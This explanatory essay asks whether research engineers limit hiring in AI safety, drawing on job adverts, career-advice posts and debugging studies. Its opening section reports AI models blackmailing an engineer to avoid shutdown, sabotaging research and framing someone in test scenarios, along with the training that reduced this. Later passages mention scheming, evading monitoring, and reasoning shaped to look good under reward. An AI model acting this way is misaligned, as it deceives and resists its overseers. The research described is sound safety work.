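# Research Engineers as a Hiring Bottleneck in AI Safety

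## What research engineers do in AI safety, and what a hiring bottleneck is

AI safety is the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of its technical work is experimental. Researchers take a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it), change something about the model or its circumstances, and measure how its behaviour changes. A research engineer builds and runs those experiments and writes the software they need. A research scientist is hired mainly to choose the questions, design the studies and interpret the results. Since 2021, several employers in the field have counted research engineers among their hardest roles to fill. Judging that claim requires knowing what research engineers do and defining more strictly than usual when a missing worker holds an organisation back.

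### One experiment, from question to result

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took drastic action in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this and what training would stop it.

The team began with three possible explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Training for other abilities might have carried over badly. Or the safety training might have been incomplete. Most of it was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude might have fallen back on whatever its original training text suggested an AI would do. The team suspected the influence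 of science fiction, which often portrays AIs as treacherous. One simple test was to change the AI's name in the scenario. Bad behaviour became more common when the AI was not called Claude, as one would expect if the model was no longer acting as the character that safety training had given it.

The team also needed a single measure of progress, so they averaged the rate of bad behaviour over three "honeypots", scenarios that offer the model a harmful shortcut to its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. To make training data, they had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, then used a language model to select only the transcripts in which the AI didn't take the shortcut. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these, which means training the existing model a little further on a small, chosen dataset. This only reduced the rate of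 bad behaviour from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed an AI behaving well in a very similar situation.

So they generated new responses with added instructions in the system prompt (the text a model receives before a conversation) telling the model to weigh its ethical position carefully, and they deleted those instructions before training. The new transcripts contained more explicit reasoning about values. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging that set to 85 million tokens, or word fragments, reduced it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, did as well with 3 million tokens.

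Much of the remaining work was checking this result. The team repeated part of the comparison with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts, in case size explained the differences. They also removed steps from the pipeline that produced the advice data. Without the step in which Claude improved the prompts, the rate was 2%, within the margin of error. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote the responses, it was 19%. Finally, they ran a broader automated audit that was very different from the training data. Training on imitation honeypots had greatly improved the honeypot score but did not improve the audit results, which were best for the model trained on advice. The difference also appears in released models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation honeypots, and it almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later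 Claude Opus 4.5.

Job adverts indicate how much of this work research engineers do. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert, online in January 2026, lists writing scripts and prompts that produce evaluation questions, building tools to test attacks on a model's safeguards, running training experiments, and contributing figures and text to papers. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes similar work in its *Research Engineer, AISI* advert. Its engineers maintain evaluation pipelines, support training runs spread over many machines, and test and document their code so that others can reproduce the results. In the Claude experiment, these tasks correspond to the data pipeline, the judge, the training runs, the scoring, the checks and part of the write-up. Choosing blackmail as a problem worth the team's time, listing the rival explanations and deciding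 to distrust a good score are left mostly to scientists and team leads.

Some of the engineer's work is mundane, such as reading many transcripts to find flaws in synthetic prompts. In its notes to Claude on improving these prompts, the team complains that too many system prompts start with "You are", that the invented users introduce themselves by name, and that their messages are longer and tidier than what real people type.

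The study followed an experiment loop, a cycle of writing code, running an experiment, checking the result and using it to decide what to run next. Kutasov and colleagues got good datasets only after several rounds of this loop, and they call iterating through many versions of the data one of the most important elements of the work. They did most of these tests by fine-tuning on example transcripts rather than by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because fine-tuning was quicker to iterate with.

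### Where they work

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models, and all three employ people to work on safety. An engineer on such a team can change how the company trains its products. For example, Anthropic has applied the methods in the Claude study to every production model since Opus 4.5.

Employers outside the labs are smaller and mostly study models that others have built. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, develops ways to measure what AI systems can do autonomously and studies whether they can evade monitoring, according to its *Careers* page. Redwood Research, another non-profit, combines technical safety research with strategic advice. Apollo Research, in London, looks for "scheming", where a model only appears to share its developers' aims and can evade their oversight. It tests frontier labs' models before release. Governments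 have also set up institutes. Britain's was founded in 2023, and its staff can compare written reasoning from several labs' models, which few outsiders see.

Experiments involve similar steps in all these places, but the effort spent on each step differs. An evaluation group may spend most of its engineering time on test scenarios and scoring, and rarely train a large model.

### Engineer, scientist, member of technical staff

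*Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a page on machine-learning writer Chip Huyen's website, describes the conventional division. Scientists come up with original ideas and usually have a doctorate or first-author papers, while engineers set up and run the experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute divides the work similarly. In its *Research Scientist, AISI* advert, scientists lead on questions, hypotheses and new methods, research engineers build prototypes, and software engineers keep the infrastructure robust. Scientists and research engineers there have the same pay bands, from £85,000 to £135,000.

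The AI Security Institute does not sharply separate research engineers from research scientists. In 2026, one of its teams hired for both jobs through a single advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which invited applicants from anywhere "along the spectrum" and asked only which way they leaned. The institute requires its scientists to be able to write experiment code and its engineers to understand what scientists need. Apollo Research goes further. Its advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025) has one list of requirements, and the company decides on a title after assessing a candidate's strengths and preferences.

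Other employers have stopped distinguishing engineers from scientists in their job titles. METR advertised the roles separately in 2024, with a higher salary range for research engineers ($180,000 to $420,000) than for research scientists ($158,000 to $365,000). By March 2026 it was merging all its researcher applications into one post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a title that covers both engineers and scientists. Anthropic's research and engineering hires also shared the title "member of technical staff" as of mid-2025, according to its *Join the team making AI safe* page.

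*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) attributes the blurring of the boundary between research and engineering to scale. Training a large model requires many processors that must keep exchanging updates, which can slow training down. One remedy is a better method of exchange, which is a computer systems problem. Another is to exchange updates less often and correct for the error, which is a machine learning problem. Choosing well between them takes someone who understands both fields, and it is hard to say whether that person is doing research or engineering.

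The argument is plausible, but its evidence is largely job adverts and companies' accounts of themselves, including Anthropic's careers page. These are good evidence of what employers ask for but weaker evidence of how staff spend their hours. Anthropic is also trying to recruit engineers, so it has an obvious reason to tell them that they will have as much say as anyone else. Its statement that all its papers include engineers as authors, often as first author, is more concrete.

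The distinction between engineers and researchers persists in recruitment even where job titles have dropped it. Anthropic said in 2025 that its candidates fell into two groups, one with mostly engineering experience and one with mostly research experience, and that it had designed its interviews accordingly. In November 2026 it was still advising people with an engineering background, on its *Shape how AI meets the world* page, to apply as engineers because they would do better in the interviews. An employer who reports a shortage of engineers may therefore be talking about a skill that several job titles share, and counting adverts by title will miss part of the demand.

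### What "bottleneck" means

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours spent several years telling people that important fields had "talent gaps", then found that the phrase had caused confusion, partly through its own fault. Its 2018 correction, *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, is still a good guide. It defines a bottleneck as the resource a field most needs to make progress. For a single employer, a hiring bottleneck is the kind of hire that would raise output the most if the employer added one more.

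When people say "we are bottlenecked on engineers", they sometimes mean only that the role is hard to fill. For example, few applicants meet the standard, or the post stays open for months. 80,000 Hours points out that this is often because the employer wants a very specific profile, and that such a shortage should not much reassure applicants. If a typical hiring round accepts 1–10% of applicants, an employer three times as likely to accept each one would still reject at least 70% of them. A hard-to-fill post may also matter little, since a team might finish just as many projects during a year-long search for a rare specialist.

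"We want more of these people" is a statement about preference. It is the easiest of the three to make, because almost any manager would accept another good engineer if it cost nothing. Stronger evidence of preference comes from a 2018 survey by 80,000 Hours, in which organisations were willing to pay a lot to keep their recent hires. But 80,000 Hours warned against concluding from this that they should hire more, because hiring brings costs, delays and risks that keeping someone does not.

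Of the three claims, only "Our output is limited by their absence" describes a bottleneck in the strict sense. It means that if one more engineer joined and nothing else changed, more work would get done. Employers can rarely observe this directly. The best sign would be that plans are agreed and senior people have time to oversee them, but nobody is available to run the experiments. The claim can easily be false even in an organisation that is desperate to hire. Several organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither money nor skilled people were their main constraint, and 80,000 Hours suggested that management capacity and the effort of coordination might be limiting them instead.

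An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose a safety team has 12 good ideas a quarter. Its senior researchers have time to supervise 6 experiments, which means agreeing the design, reading interim results and reviewing the write-up. Each engineer can run 2. The number of experiments the team completes is then the smallest of three figures:

completed = min(ideas, supervision, 2 × engineers)

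| Engineers | Ideas | Experiments the engineers can run | Experiments the seniors can supervise | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, after hiring another supervisor | 12 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

When a team has two engineers, its leader can truthfully say that engineers are the bottleneck. Hiring a third raises output from 4 to 6. A fourth adds nothing, because supervision is now the limit. The leader may still find engineers hard to recruit and want more for next year, but the claim that matters, that hiring another engineer would raise output, is now false. With three engineers, the team needs both another engineer and another supervisor to increase output. Once it has the extra supervisor, engineers are the limit again.

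Real teams are less rigid. A strong engineer may need little supervision or may take over some of it, and an extra engineer can build tools that save everyone's time. These factors make the numbers less stark, but a true claim about a bottleneck can still become false because people acted on it.

By late 2018, 80,000 Hours had already seen some bottlenecks ease. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not distinguish between the best of them. Its list that year of the people AI work most lacked included machine-learning researchers, operations staff, strategy researchers and policy experts, but not engineers. It also noted that employers usually talk about their needs over the next year or so, while someone deciding whether to retrain is thinking about the next 5 to 20 years. A person who spends two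 years training as an engineer in response to a real shortage may find that the jobs have been filled and nobody is free to supervise another hire.

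## The case that engineers are the scarcest hire

80,000 Hours did not include engineers in its 2018 list of scarce AI staff. Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, described them as the scarcest in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 November 2021. "We are bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent," Jones wrote. "Specifically engineering talent." "Aligned" here seems to mean sharing the company's concern about where AI is heading. Jones added that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but that "a shortage of great engineers" was limiting its safety work.

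This is a bottleneck claim in the strict sense, because Jones compared engineers with the other people Anthropic could hire and argued that the lack of engineers was reducing how much safety work got done.

### Why 2021 was different

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did well on a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Jones argued that GPT-3 might already have some of the faults that people feared in future systems, and that solving them there might help to solve them later, but did not argue that GPT-3 itself was dangerous. People in AI safety could now run experiments, whereas before they could mostly only reason about what might go wrong.

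A team at OpenAI gave much the same reason for its work to "align" GPT-3, meaning to make the model do what its users and developers intend. In *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a member of the team argued that the model was similar enough to the advanced systems people worried about that the team could tackle key problems without relying on speculative analogies.

These experiments need a lot of software. A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one processor, so researchers need code that splits it across many, as well as code that prepares data, launches runs and records the results. Jones put the size of these projects at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had spent time learning to build such software before about mid-2020, and Jones wrote that Anthropic could see the gap when recruiting.

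The post also describes a change in the division of labour. Under the older arrangement, researchers write a prototype, which is the enjoyable part, and hand it to engineers to tidy up. That works when a prototype is a short script. When even the first version of an experiment has to run on a very large model, writing it takes serious engineering, so whoever writes it does both jobs. Jones offered some anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of the purest engineers at Anthropic spent weeks studying learning curves (plots of how a model improves as it trains) and trying variations in model design, while one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that programs use to call each other. The new hire who had most excited Jones's colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

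Jones thought the old picture of engineers' work was making recruitment harder. Engineers who expected to spend their days tidying up other people's ideas applied for research posts instead, where interviewers judged them on things they were worse at. If so, some of the missing engineers had already applied to Anthropic or similar organizations and been rejected because they applied for the wrong role.

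Anthropic had few requirements for its engineers. Every one had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety and was easy to get on with. Many also had experience of distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) or numerical computing, could read machine-learning papers, or had a rare speciality such as security, but several had at most one of these extras. The job adverts used titles like "research engineer" and "infrastructure engineer" because applicants thought of themselves in those terms, but the company mostly wanted good generalists.

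Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Experiments on large models are now among the most useful kinds of safety work.
2. These experiments need serious software from the first prototype on, so engineering sets how fast they go.
3. Few people who want to work on safety can write that software.
4. The other things an experiment needs, such as good ideas, supervision and money, are in better supply.

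Jones argued for the first three and only implied the last. The conclusion still depends on the last, because a team whose supervision is even slower than its engineering gains nothing from another engineer.

### How far safety work had become experimental

Jones cautioned that experiments "are not and should never be the entirety of the field". But others were making the same bet in 2021. Redwood Research had ten staff that October, when its leaders, including chief technology officer Buck Shlegeris, answered questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021). Redwood was trying to change a fiction-writing language model so that it never continued a story by describing someone getting injured. It paid people to look for passages that would cause the model to do this, then trained the model on what they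 found. Redwood wanted to get good at a simple, manual version of a technique that more ambitious plans would need, and nobody there thought injuries in fiction were the real problem.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, guessed in the same discussion that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work that existing models made possible. He thought there might be ten or more untried projects as helpful as *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study that trained a model on people's choices between competing summaries. If he was right, there was plenty for new engineers to build.

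Shlegeris was less sure that building would be enough, and said he would be surprised if anyone found techniques that deserved confidence without more progress in theory. Redwood did not plan to do much theory itself and expected to collaborate with people elsewhere who did. So the value of an extra engineer at Redwood depended partly on theoretical work done elsewhere.

### How much of the work is engineering

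The strongest evidence that engineering limits the pace of research comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces its output. For years the main obstacle was superposition. A model seems to store more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and is hard to interpret. In October 2023 Anthropic showed, on a tiny model, that a method called dictionary learning could get around this by breaking the model's internal activity into a much larger set of features that are easier to interpret.

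The remaining task was to do the same with a large model. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advert, online in April 2024, the team wrote that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge", and that it was interested in hiring for the role "now more than ever". The listed projects included pipelines that collect and analyse a large model's internal activity, training that runs in parallel on many processors, and a tool that lets a researcher look inside a large model from an ordinary notebook. The salary was $280,000 to $520,000, before equity.

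A job advert is weak evidence of need, because it is written to attract applicants. But this one gave a technical reason why engineers had become more valuable to the team at that moment, and the reason could be tested. About a month later Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. A member of the interpretability team wrote that the paper would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without research engineers solving very hard engineering problems, and pointed to its long list of contributions to infrastructure and tooling. The comment was a reply to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report on interviews with employers by MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers. The commenter thought the report gave research engineers too little weight.

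The paper shows that the work needs engineers. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic was short of them, since the team finished the project with the engineers it had. A shortage would make projects start late or not at all, which outsiders do not see.

80,000 Hours' *Software engineering career review* (February 2022) makes a different argument, about money. Experiments on very large models can cost millions of dollars each, so even a small gain in efficiency is worth a lot. The review cites Chris Olah, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, as having argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Anthropic's systems researcher could easily raise the company's efficiency by at least 10%. For an organisation that spends $20 million a year, that gain is worth $2 million, several times a good salary. This is close to a direct estimate of what one more hire adds, which employers rarely offer.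 However, it applies best to the first such hire, because later hires will find smaller inefficiencies once the worst have been removed. It also applies much better to a company that trains large models than to a non-profit that studies models other people have trained.

The smaller organisations needed a different kind of engineering. In a recruitment notice, METR (formerly ARC Evals) sought an engineering lead and a senior software engineer for its internal testing platform. The notice gives the example of a hundred isolated containers, each with an AI agent working on a different task. Redwood wanted an infrastructure engineer who could build web systems quickly and well. Shlegeris said some people without much professional experience were qualified because they had written a lot of Python and built websites as a hobby. He thought someone with no background in machine learning would probably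 find it easier to get good at this work than at the machine-learning side.

That doesn't fit well with Jones's account. Both employers wanted fast, capable programmers, and neither thought a doctorate mattered much. But Jones was describing people who could work in codebases of hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, while Shlegeris was describing a role that a gifted hobbyist might fill. The claim that AI safety is short of engineers covers both jobs, but evidence that one is hard to fill is little evidence that the other is.

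### How rare the skill was

Jones reported having spoken to several other AI safety organisations that felt the same way, but the post does not name them. The list of groups at the end, to which readers should apply, cannot show which ones Jones meant, because it has changed since publication and now includes Apollo Research, which launched in 2023.

A reader who worked at Cohere, which builds language models, replied in a personal capacity that the company was expanding its safety team fast and that technical talent of the kind Jones described was one of its major bottlenecks. 80,000 Hours wrote that cutting-edge AI safety research was short of software engineers, and that the experts it had consulted expected this "to remain a key bottleneck in AI safety research for many years". People at many organisations, in and out of AI safety, had also told it that extremely talented software engineers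 were very hard to hire.

These sources are not independent. The career review thanks Jones for comments, along with Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders. It also repeats, almost word for word, Jones's test of whether a reader is ready to apply, which is whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work. The Cohere employee was answering Jones's post. Much of the published case for a general shortage in 2021 and 2022 therefore came from one company, Anthropic, and people who had been talking to it. Anthropic was probably in the best position to know its own needs, but it knew less about those of other organizations.

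Readers objected in the replies that willing people were plentiful and employers were turning them away. One self-taught programmer, who had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety, felt that people in the field kept announcing an emergency and then implying that only a top-1% programmer living in the right place could help. Others could not move, including an engineer in Ukraine and another who was raising a child and could only work part-time from home. Jones answered that Anthropic required people to work in person and was unlikely to change that soon.

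About 500 people applied to a machine learning training course that Redwood ran for people who wanted to do this kind of work. Redwood raised the number of places from 20 to 30, enough to admit 6% of applicants. One reader quoted its rejection message, in which Redwood regretted turning down many applicants who seemed "very promising and competent".

Jones would presumably reply that the shortage was of great engineers, and that 500 applications to a beginners' course are no evidence about them. That is a fair point, because in a large shared codebase a weak engineer can take up more of their colleagues' time than they save, so an employer can be desperate for staff and still right to reject most applicants. But where an engineer in Ukraine could have passed the interview, the employer's location rules had helped to create the shortage, and it would be a mistake to say that few people have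 the skill.

Jones estimated that a good software developer with no knowledge of machine learning could learn enough in the equivalent of a few months' full-time work, provided they already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability. After that, a lack of machine-learning knowledge would no longer be what kept them from getting a job. 80,000 Hours had also come to think that engineers without machine-learning experience could move into AI safety more easily than it had once believed.

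If they were right, employers were short of excellent software engineers who wanted to work on safety, would relocate, and could be persuaded to leave their jobs, rather than people with machine-learning knowledge. The wider technology industry employs a very large number of excellent software engineers. So the claim that few people in AI safety had the skill was true in 2021, as far as anyone can tell, but it described who had joined the field by then, not a limit on who could. That shortage should shrink once enough engineers hear about the work, which may be why Jones wrote the post.

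### What else was short

Employers' own statements are most useful on this last step, because several employers named limits unrelated to engineers, often while trying to recruit engineers. These admissions deserve more trust than the adverts around them, since an employer gains little by telling potential applicants that it may run out of good projects or that its managers are overstretched.

When a reader asked about Redwood's biggest bottlenecks over the next five years, Shlegeris listed three. Redwood might struggle to hire people who were good at some combination of leading machine-learning projects, carrying them out, and reasoning about how best to attack the alignment problem. It might also lack compelling enough applied research to do, because theory was underdeveloped, or find it hard to stay functional and coordinated as it grew. Research engineers carry out projects, but Shlegeris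 listed that skill as only part of a combination that also included leading projects and choosing research directions. A separate answer partly supported Jones's view, describing much of the research Redwood wanted to do as "not super bottlenecked" on having the top machine-learning researchers. That research needed a mixture of skills, including unglamorous ones such as deciding how to give feedback to the people who labelled data.

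Thomas thought the field as a whole needed three things: more tractable projects that people expected to help, which a lack of theory might be limiting; organisations in which people could coordinate on those projects; and people who would attack the problem if given such an organisation. Thomas guessed that about 100 people were working on alignment because of the risk of catastrophe, and that 30 to 100 more would start if the right institutions existed. If that guess was even roughly right, the field in 2021 could have grown by about a third, and perhaps doubled, by creating places for people to work, without persuading or training anybody. Redwood saw itself as one such place. It would collect project ideas from researchers across the field, hire researchers and engineers to carry them out, and provide the management.

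Thomas also argued that clearer theoretical plans for aligning very capable AI would make it easier to define projects that need engineering, a point Jones's argument leaves out. On this view, demand for engineers rises and falls with the supply of ideas worth building.

Redwood's hiring posts also support this view, though more weakly. On 29 November 2021, six days after Jones's post, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) listed vacancies in order of how much Redwood wanted more applications. A generalist came first and research and engineering staff second, ahead of an operations manager, someone to look after members of the office space Redwood shared with other organisations, and a sous chef. The order was subject to change within a month. The next spring, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles (Operations and Technical)* (Jessica W and billzito,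 2022) announced a hiring round for operations staff and mentioned technical jobs among the "other roles" open to applicants.

This evidence is limited. An employer may want more applications for a post only because it has received too few, and Redwood had recently heard from some 500 people with technical ambitions. Generalists might have been harder to attract in a given month even if engineers were more valuable to have. Still, if a lack of engineers had been holding Redwood back as sharply as Jones described at Anthropic, one would expect engineers to top at least one of the two lists.

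In its notice about the testing platform, METR also described high-quality feedback on the behaviour of the AI agents it was testing as "a key bottleneck" to improving their performance. To get that feedback, it wanted a manager who could recruit and supervise skilled contractors.

The closest match to Jones's position outside Anthropic came from Apollo Research in 2023, when it was hiring for two teams, one that tested models for deceptive behaviour and one that studied their internals. Apollo wrote that it had settled on a good research agenda for each, so it was "not bottlenecked by ideas" and could easily run more work in parallel if it had more people. It was also confident that it could fit them into the existing teams. Apollo thus denied that either ideas or the capacity to absorb newcomers was the tighter limit, which Jones had not addressed. However, this was a recruitment post from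 a small organisation that had not yet had to manage those newcomers, and it sought scientists as well as engineers. The number of offers, one to three for the interpretability team and two to four for the other, would also depend on "funding and fit", so Apollo was partly limited by money.

In July 2024, OpenAI was also advertising on a job board for a research engineer in *AI Alignment*. The advert sought research engineers and research scientists to design and run experiments. OpenAI wanted both kinds of people, as it had when it was aligning GPT-3, but the advert is not evidence that engineers were harder to find or more valuable to add.

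Engineers were not the only limit on the growth of Anthropic's interpretability team, even though the case for them was strongest there. The team member who had called *Scaling Monosemanticity* impossible without research engineers also passed on a warning, in the same reply to MATS, that the team's growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". The team was finding it hard to hire a manager who had a background in research or engineering and enjoyed managing people and projects.

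## What "strong" means: experiment speed, debugging and command of a large codebase

Jones claimed in 2021 that AI safety lacked great engineers. If nobody can say what a strong engineer does that an average one doesn't, outsiders can't check whether strong engineers are rare, and an employer can explain any rejection by saying the applicant wasn't strong enough. Most descriptions of the standard by experienced researchers and employers come down to running experiments quickly, finding errors that give no warning, and working safely in a large codebase that other people wrote.

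### Experiment speed

Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is MATS's central example of an "Iterator", its word for a strong empirical researcher who runs many experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) sets an unusually explicit standard, with a rough weight for each ability. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, of which 45 points are for speed of implementation and 25 for getting things to work at all. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, clear communication for 5%, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, for 5%.

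Perez describes someone doing very well as discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked. Someone at that level produces more results in a week than a supervisor can review in an hour-long meeting, so they have to choose which ones to show.

Engineers gain most of their experiment speed by choosing quick, simple experiments. Perez recommends testing an idea first by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then by adding worked examples to the prompt, then by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning comes next, and reinforcement learning is a last resort because it takes longer and needs more complicated code. This order lets the engineer drop bad ideas early.

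Perez also fits experiments to the working day. An experiment of up to about 16 hours can run overnight. The engineer reads the result in the morning, decides what to try next, writes the code and starts the next run that evening. A 30-hour run that starts at 6pm on Monday ends at midnight on Tuesday, so nobody reads the result until Wednesday morning and the project moves at half the pace. To keep runs short, Perez suggests using a smaller model, shorter prompts, or a test set of 300 to 1,000 examples.

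Computing power costs money even when idle, so a strong engineer also has the next run ready when processors become free. MATS's 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, describes experienced Iterators as knowing exactly what they will run at that moment. They also predict how each experiment will turn out, which makes a surprising result easier to notice.

A slow engineer may build a general tool before knowing whether the idea works, wait for one run to finish before thinking about the next, or stay stuck for days without asking for help. But a fast engineer can still learn little if they run dozens of nearly identical experiments or write code so messy that every new experiment takes longer than the last. Perez advises a heavy bias towards speed until poor code is clearly slowing the project, and then fixing the code.

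The direct measure of this skill is the time from agreeing on an idea to having a trustworthy first result. Employers seldom see that before they hire someone, so they use substitutes. MATS suggested two for identifying the better Iterator. One is the number of papers or code contributions, when comparing postdoctoral researchers with equal time in academia and work of equal quality. The other is finishing time, when comparing people with the same score on CodeSignal, a timed programming test. The test is easy to run, but it measures how fast someone solves a problem that another person has already defined, while much of Perez's advice is about deciding which problem to solve first.

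Perez's weights reflect one supervisor's preferences and apply only to highly experimental work on language models, excluding interpretability. Perez was still bad at implementing ideas quickly after about six months of research, but thought most people could become good or great by these criteria with 6 to 18 months of trying. If that is right, experiment speed is scarce partly because few people have had the practice, and employers or training programmes could teach it to more people.

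### Debugging

Ordinary software often crashes or does something visibly odd when it goes wrong, but machine-learning code can contain a serious mistake and still run to the end. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. It will do this from almost any starting point, including a broken one, so a falling loss shows that the model is learning something but not that the code is correct.

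Such silent bugs are common even in professional software. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how three software frameworks trained five open models, most of them new. It reports 61 problems found at Amazon in September and October 2026, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed checks for stable training from start to finish.

One involved gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of its layers contains 32 small networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Each expert stores its weights in grids of numbers called matrices. When one framework loaded the model, its conversion code transposed a matrix in every expert, swapping the rows and columns.

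Software usually catches this mistake, because a matrix with 3 rows and 5 columns doesn't fit where the program expects 5 rows and 3 columns. These matrices were square, so they fit either way and there was no error message. Training began and the loss fell, as it should. The run passed the whole-run checks, which tested whether training was stable but not the value of the loss.

The clue was the starting loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With the model loaded properly, the loss started at 1.48, which corresponds to a typical p of about 23%. With the transposed matrices, it started at 17.08, or a typical p of about 1 in 26 million. A model that guessed evenly among gpt-oss-20b's roughly 200,000 possible tokens would have had a loss of ln(200,000), or about 12.2, so the damaged model was doing much worse than random guessing.

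An engineer who had written down the expected starting loss would have stopped the run within minutes, while one who looked only at the shape of the curve would have seen a steep fall and might have been pleased.

At Amazon, a coding agent working under a human reviewer found the mistake by reading the conversion code. A separate test then confirmed it. The test trains the model for a single step in the framework and again in the model's own published code, using the same data, and compares the gradients (the adjustments that training proposes for each weight). For each part of the model it computes

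s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the published code's gradient, and the bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. If the two agree exactly, s is zero. Rounding and other noise mean that they rarely do, so the test fails only when s is more than four times the normal noise. In a calibration on three models, healthy runs stayed at or below 3.44 times the noise, while the faulty ones that failed were at least 4.35 times above it. The threshold separated them, though without much room to spare.

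Checking the starting loss would not have exposed every bug that Wen and colleagues found. Another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came with a template that shows where each reply ends, but the framework's loss mask, which marks the tokens a model should learn from, left out the token that ends a reply. The loss fell normally as the model learned from the rest of each conversation, but the model was not trained to end its replies. Wen and colleagues caught this by comparing every training example with a version built from the official template. An engineer without their system could print a few examples with the trained tokens marked and read them.

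Engineers have standard checks for new code. One is to train on a single small batch of data until the model has nearly memorised it. If it can't, part of the model is probably disconnected. Another is to replace one example in a batch and check that the predictions for the others don't change. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 such checks into a tool that takes about a second to run on a typical model. The batch test found an error in a published image model.

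The tool detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys planted in 191 models of unfamiliar types, but it did much worse on bugs that occurred naturally. Gwardys examined 46 of these, 28 reproduced from a programmers' forum and 18 silent training errors from an earlier study, and judged that only six could be caught by any tool that tests a model before training. The standard checks are worth the second they take, but they leave most of the debugging to the engineer.

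Organisations that never train a model also depend on software that fails silently. *Ekka* (2026) covers 70 reported errors of this kind in programs that run finished models for users. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was normal-looking text from a model that scored worse on standard tests. Such bugs can mislead groups that measure dangerous abilities, because a model that runs badly will look less capable, and so safer, than it is. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool that found three previously unreported silent bugs in widely used training software from large companies, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

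A bug that went unnoticed for a long time at Anthropic affected safety research. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. If the reward process in training can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it less useful for monitoring. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

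Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for this and estimates that someone who read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system received would probably have caught the error. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of examples, so a sample of 100 would have missed it at least 99% of the time.

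Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error would take one person a few hours, and building a process to prevent such errors a couple of weeks. It admitted that these were outsiders' guesses. It also said that the person reading the examples had to know that the reward system wasn't supposed to see the reasoning. Debugging in general requires this kind of knowledge, because nobody can spot a wrong result without a clear idea of the right one.

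Poor debugging shows up as late reruns, results that change when a colleague repeats the experiment, and conclusions that a team later withdraws. Good debugging is much harder to see, because when an engineer catches a bad result on the first day, nothing seems to have gone wrong on the project.

### Command of a large codebase

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab wants to record some extra information during training. They must find the part of the system that handles it, work out what else depends on that part, make a small change, test it, and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before accepting. No one can read all of a codebase with millions of lines, so much of the skill is knowing which parts they can ignore.

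Interviewees in the 2024 MATS report set a very high bar for software skill in virtually all roles at frontier labs. According to the report, this is because virtually everything these companies do involves code written in-house, so good code in one place makes later work easier everywhere else. The report also says many developers "risk drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's, DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Outsiders can't practise on that code before they arrive.

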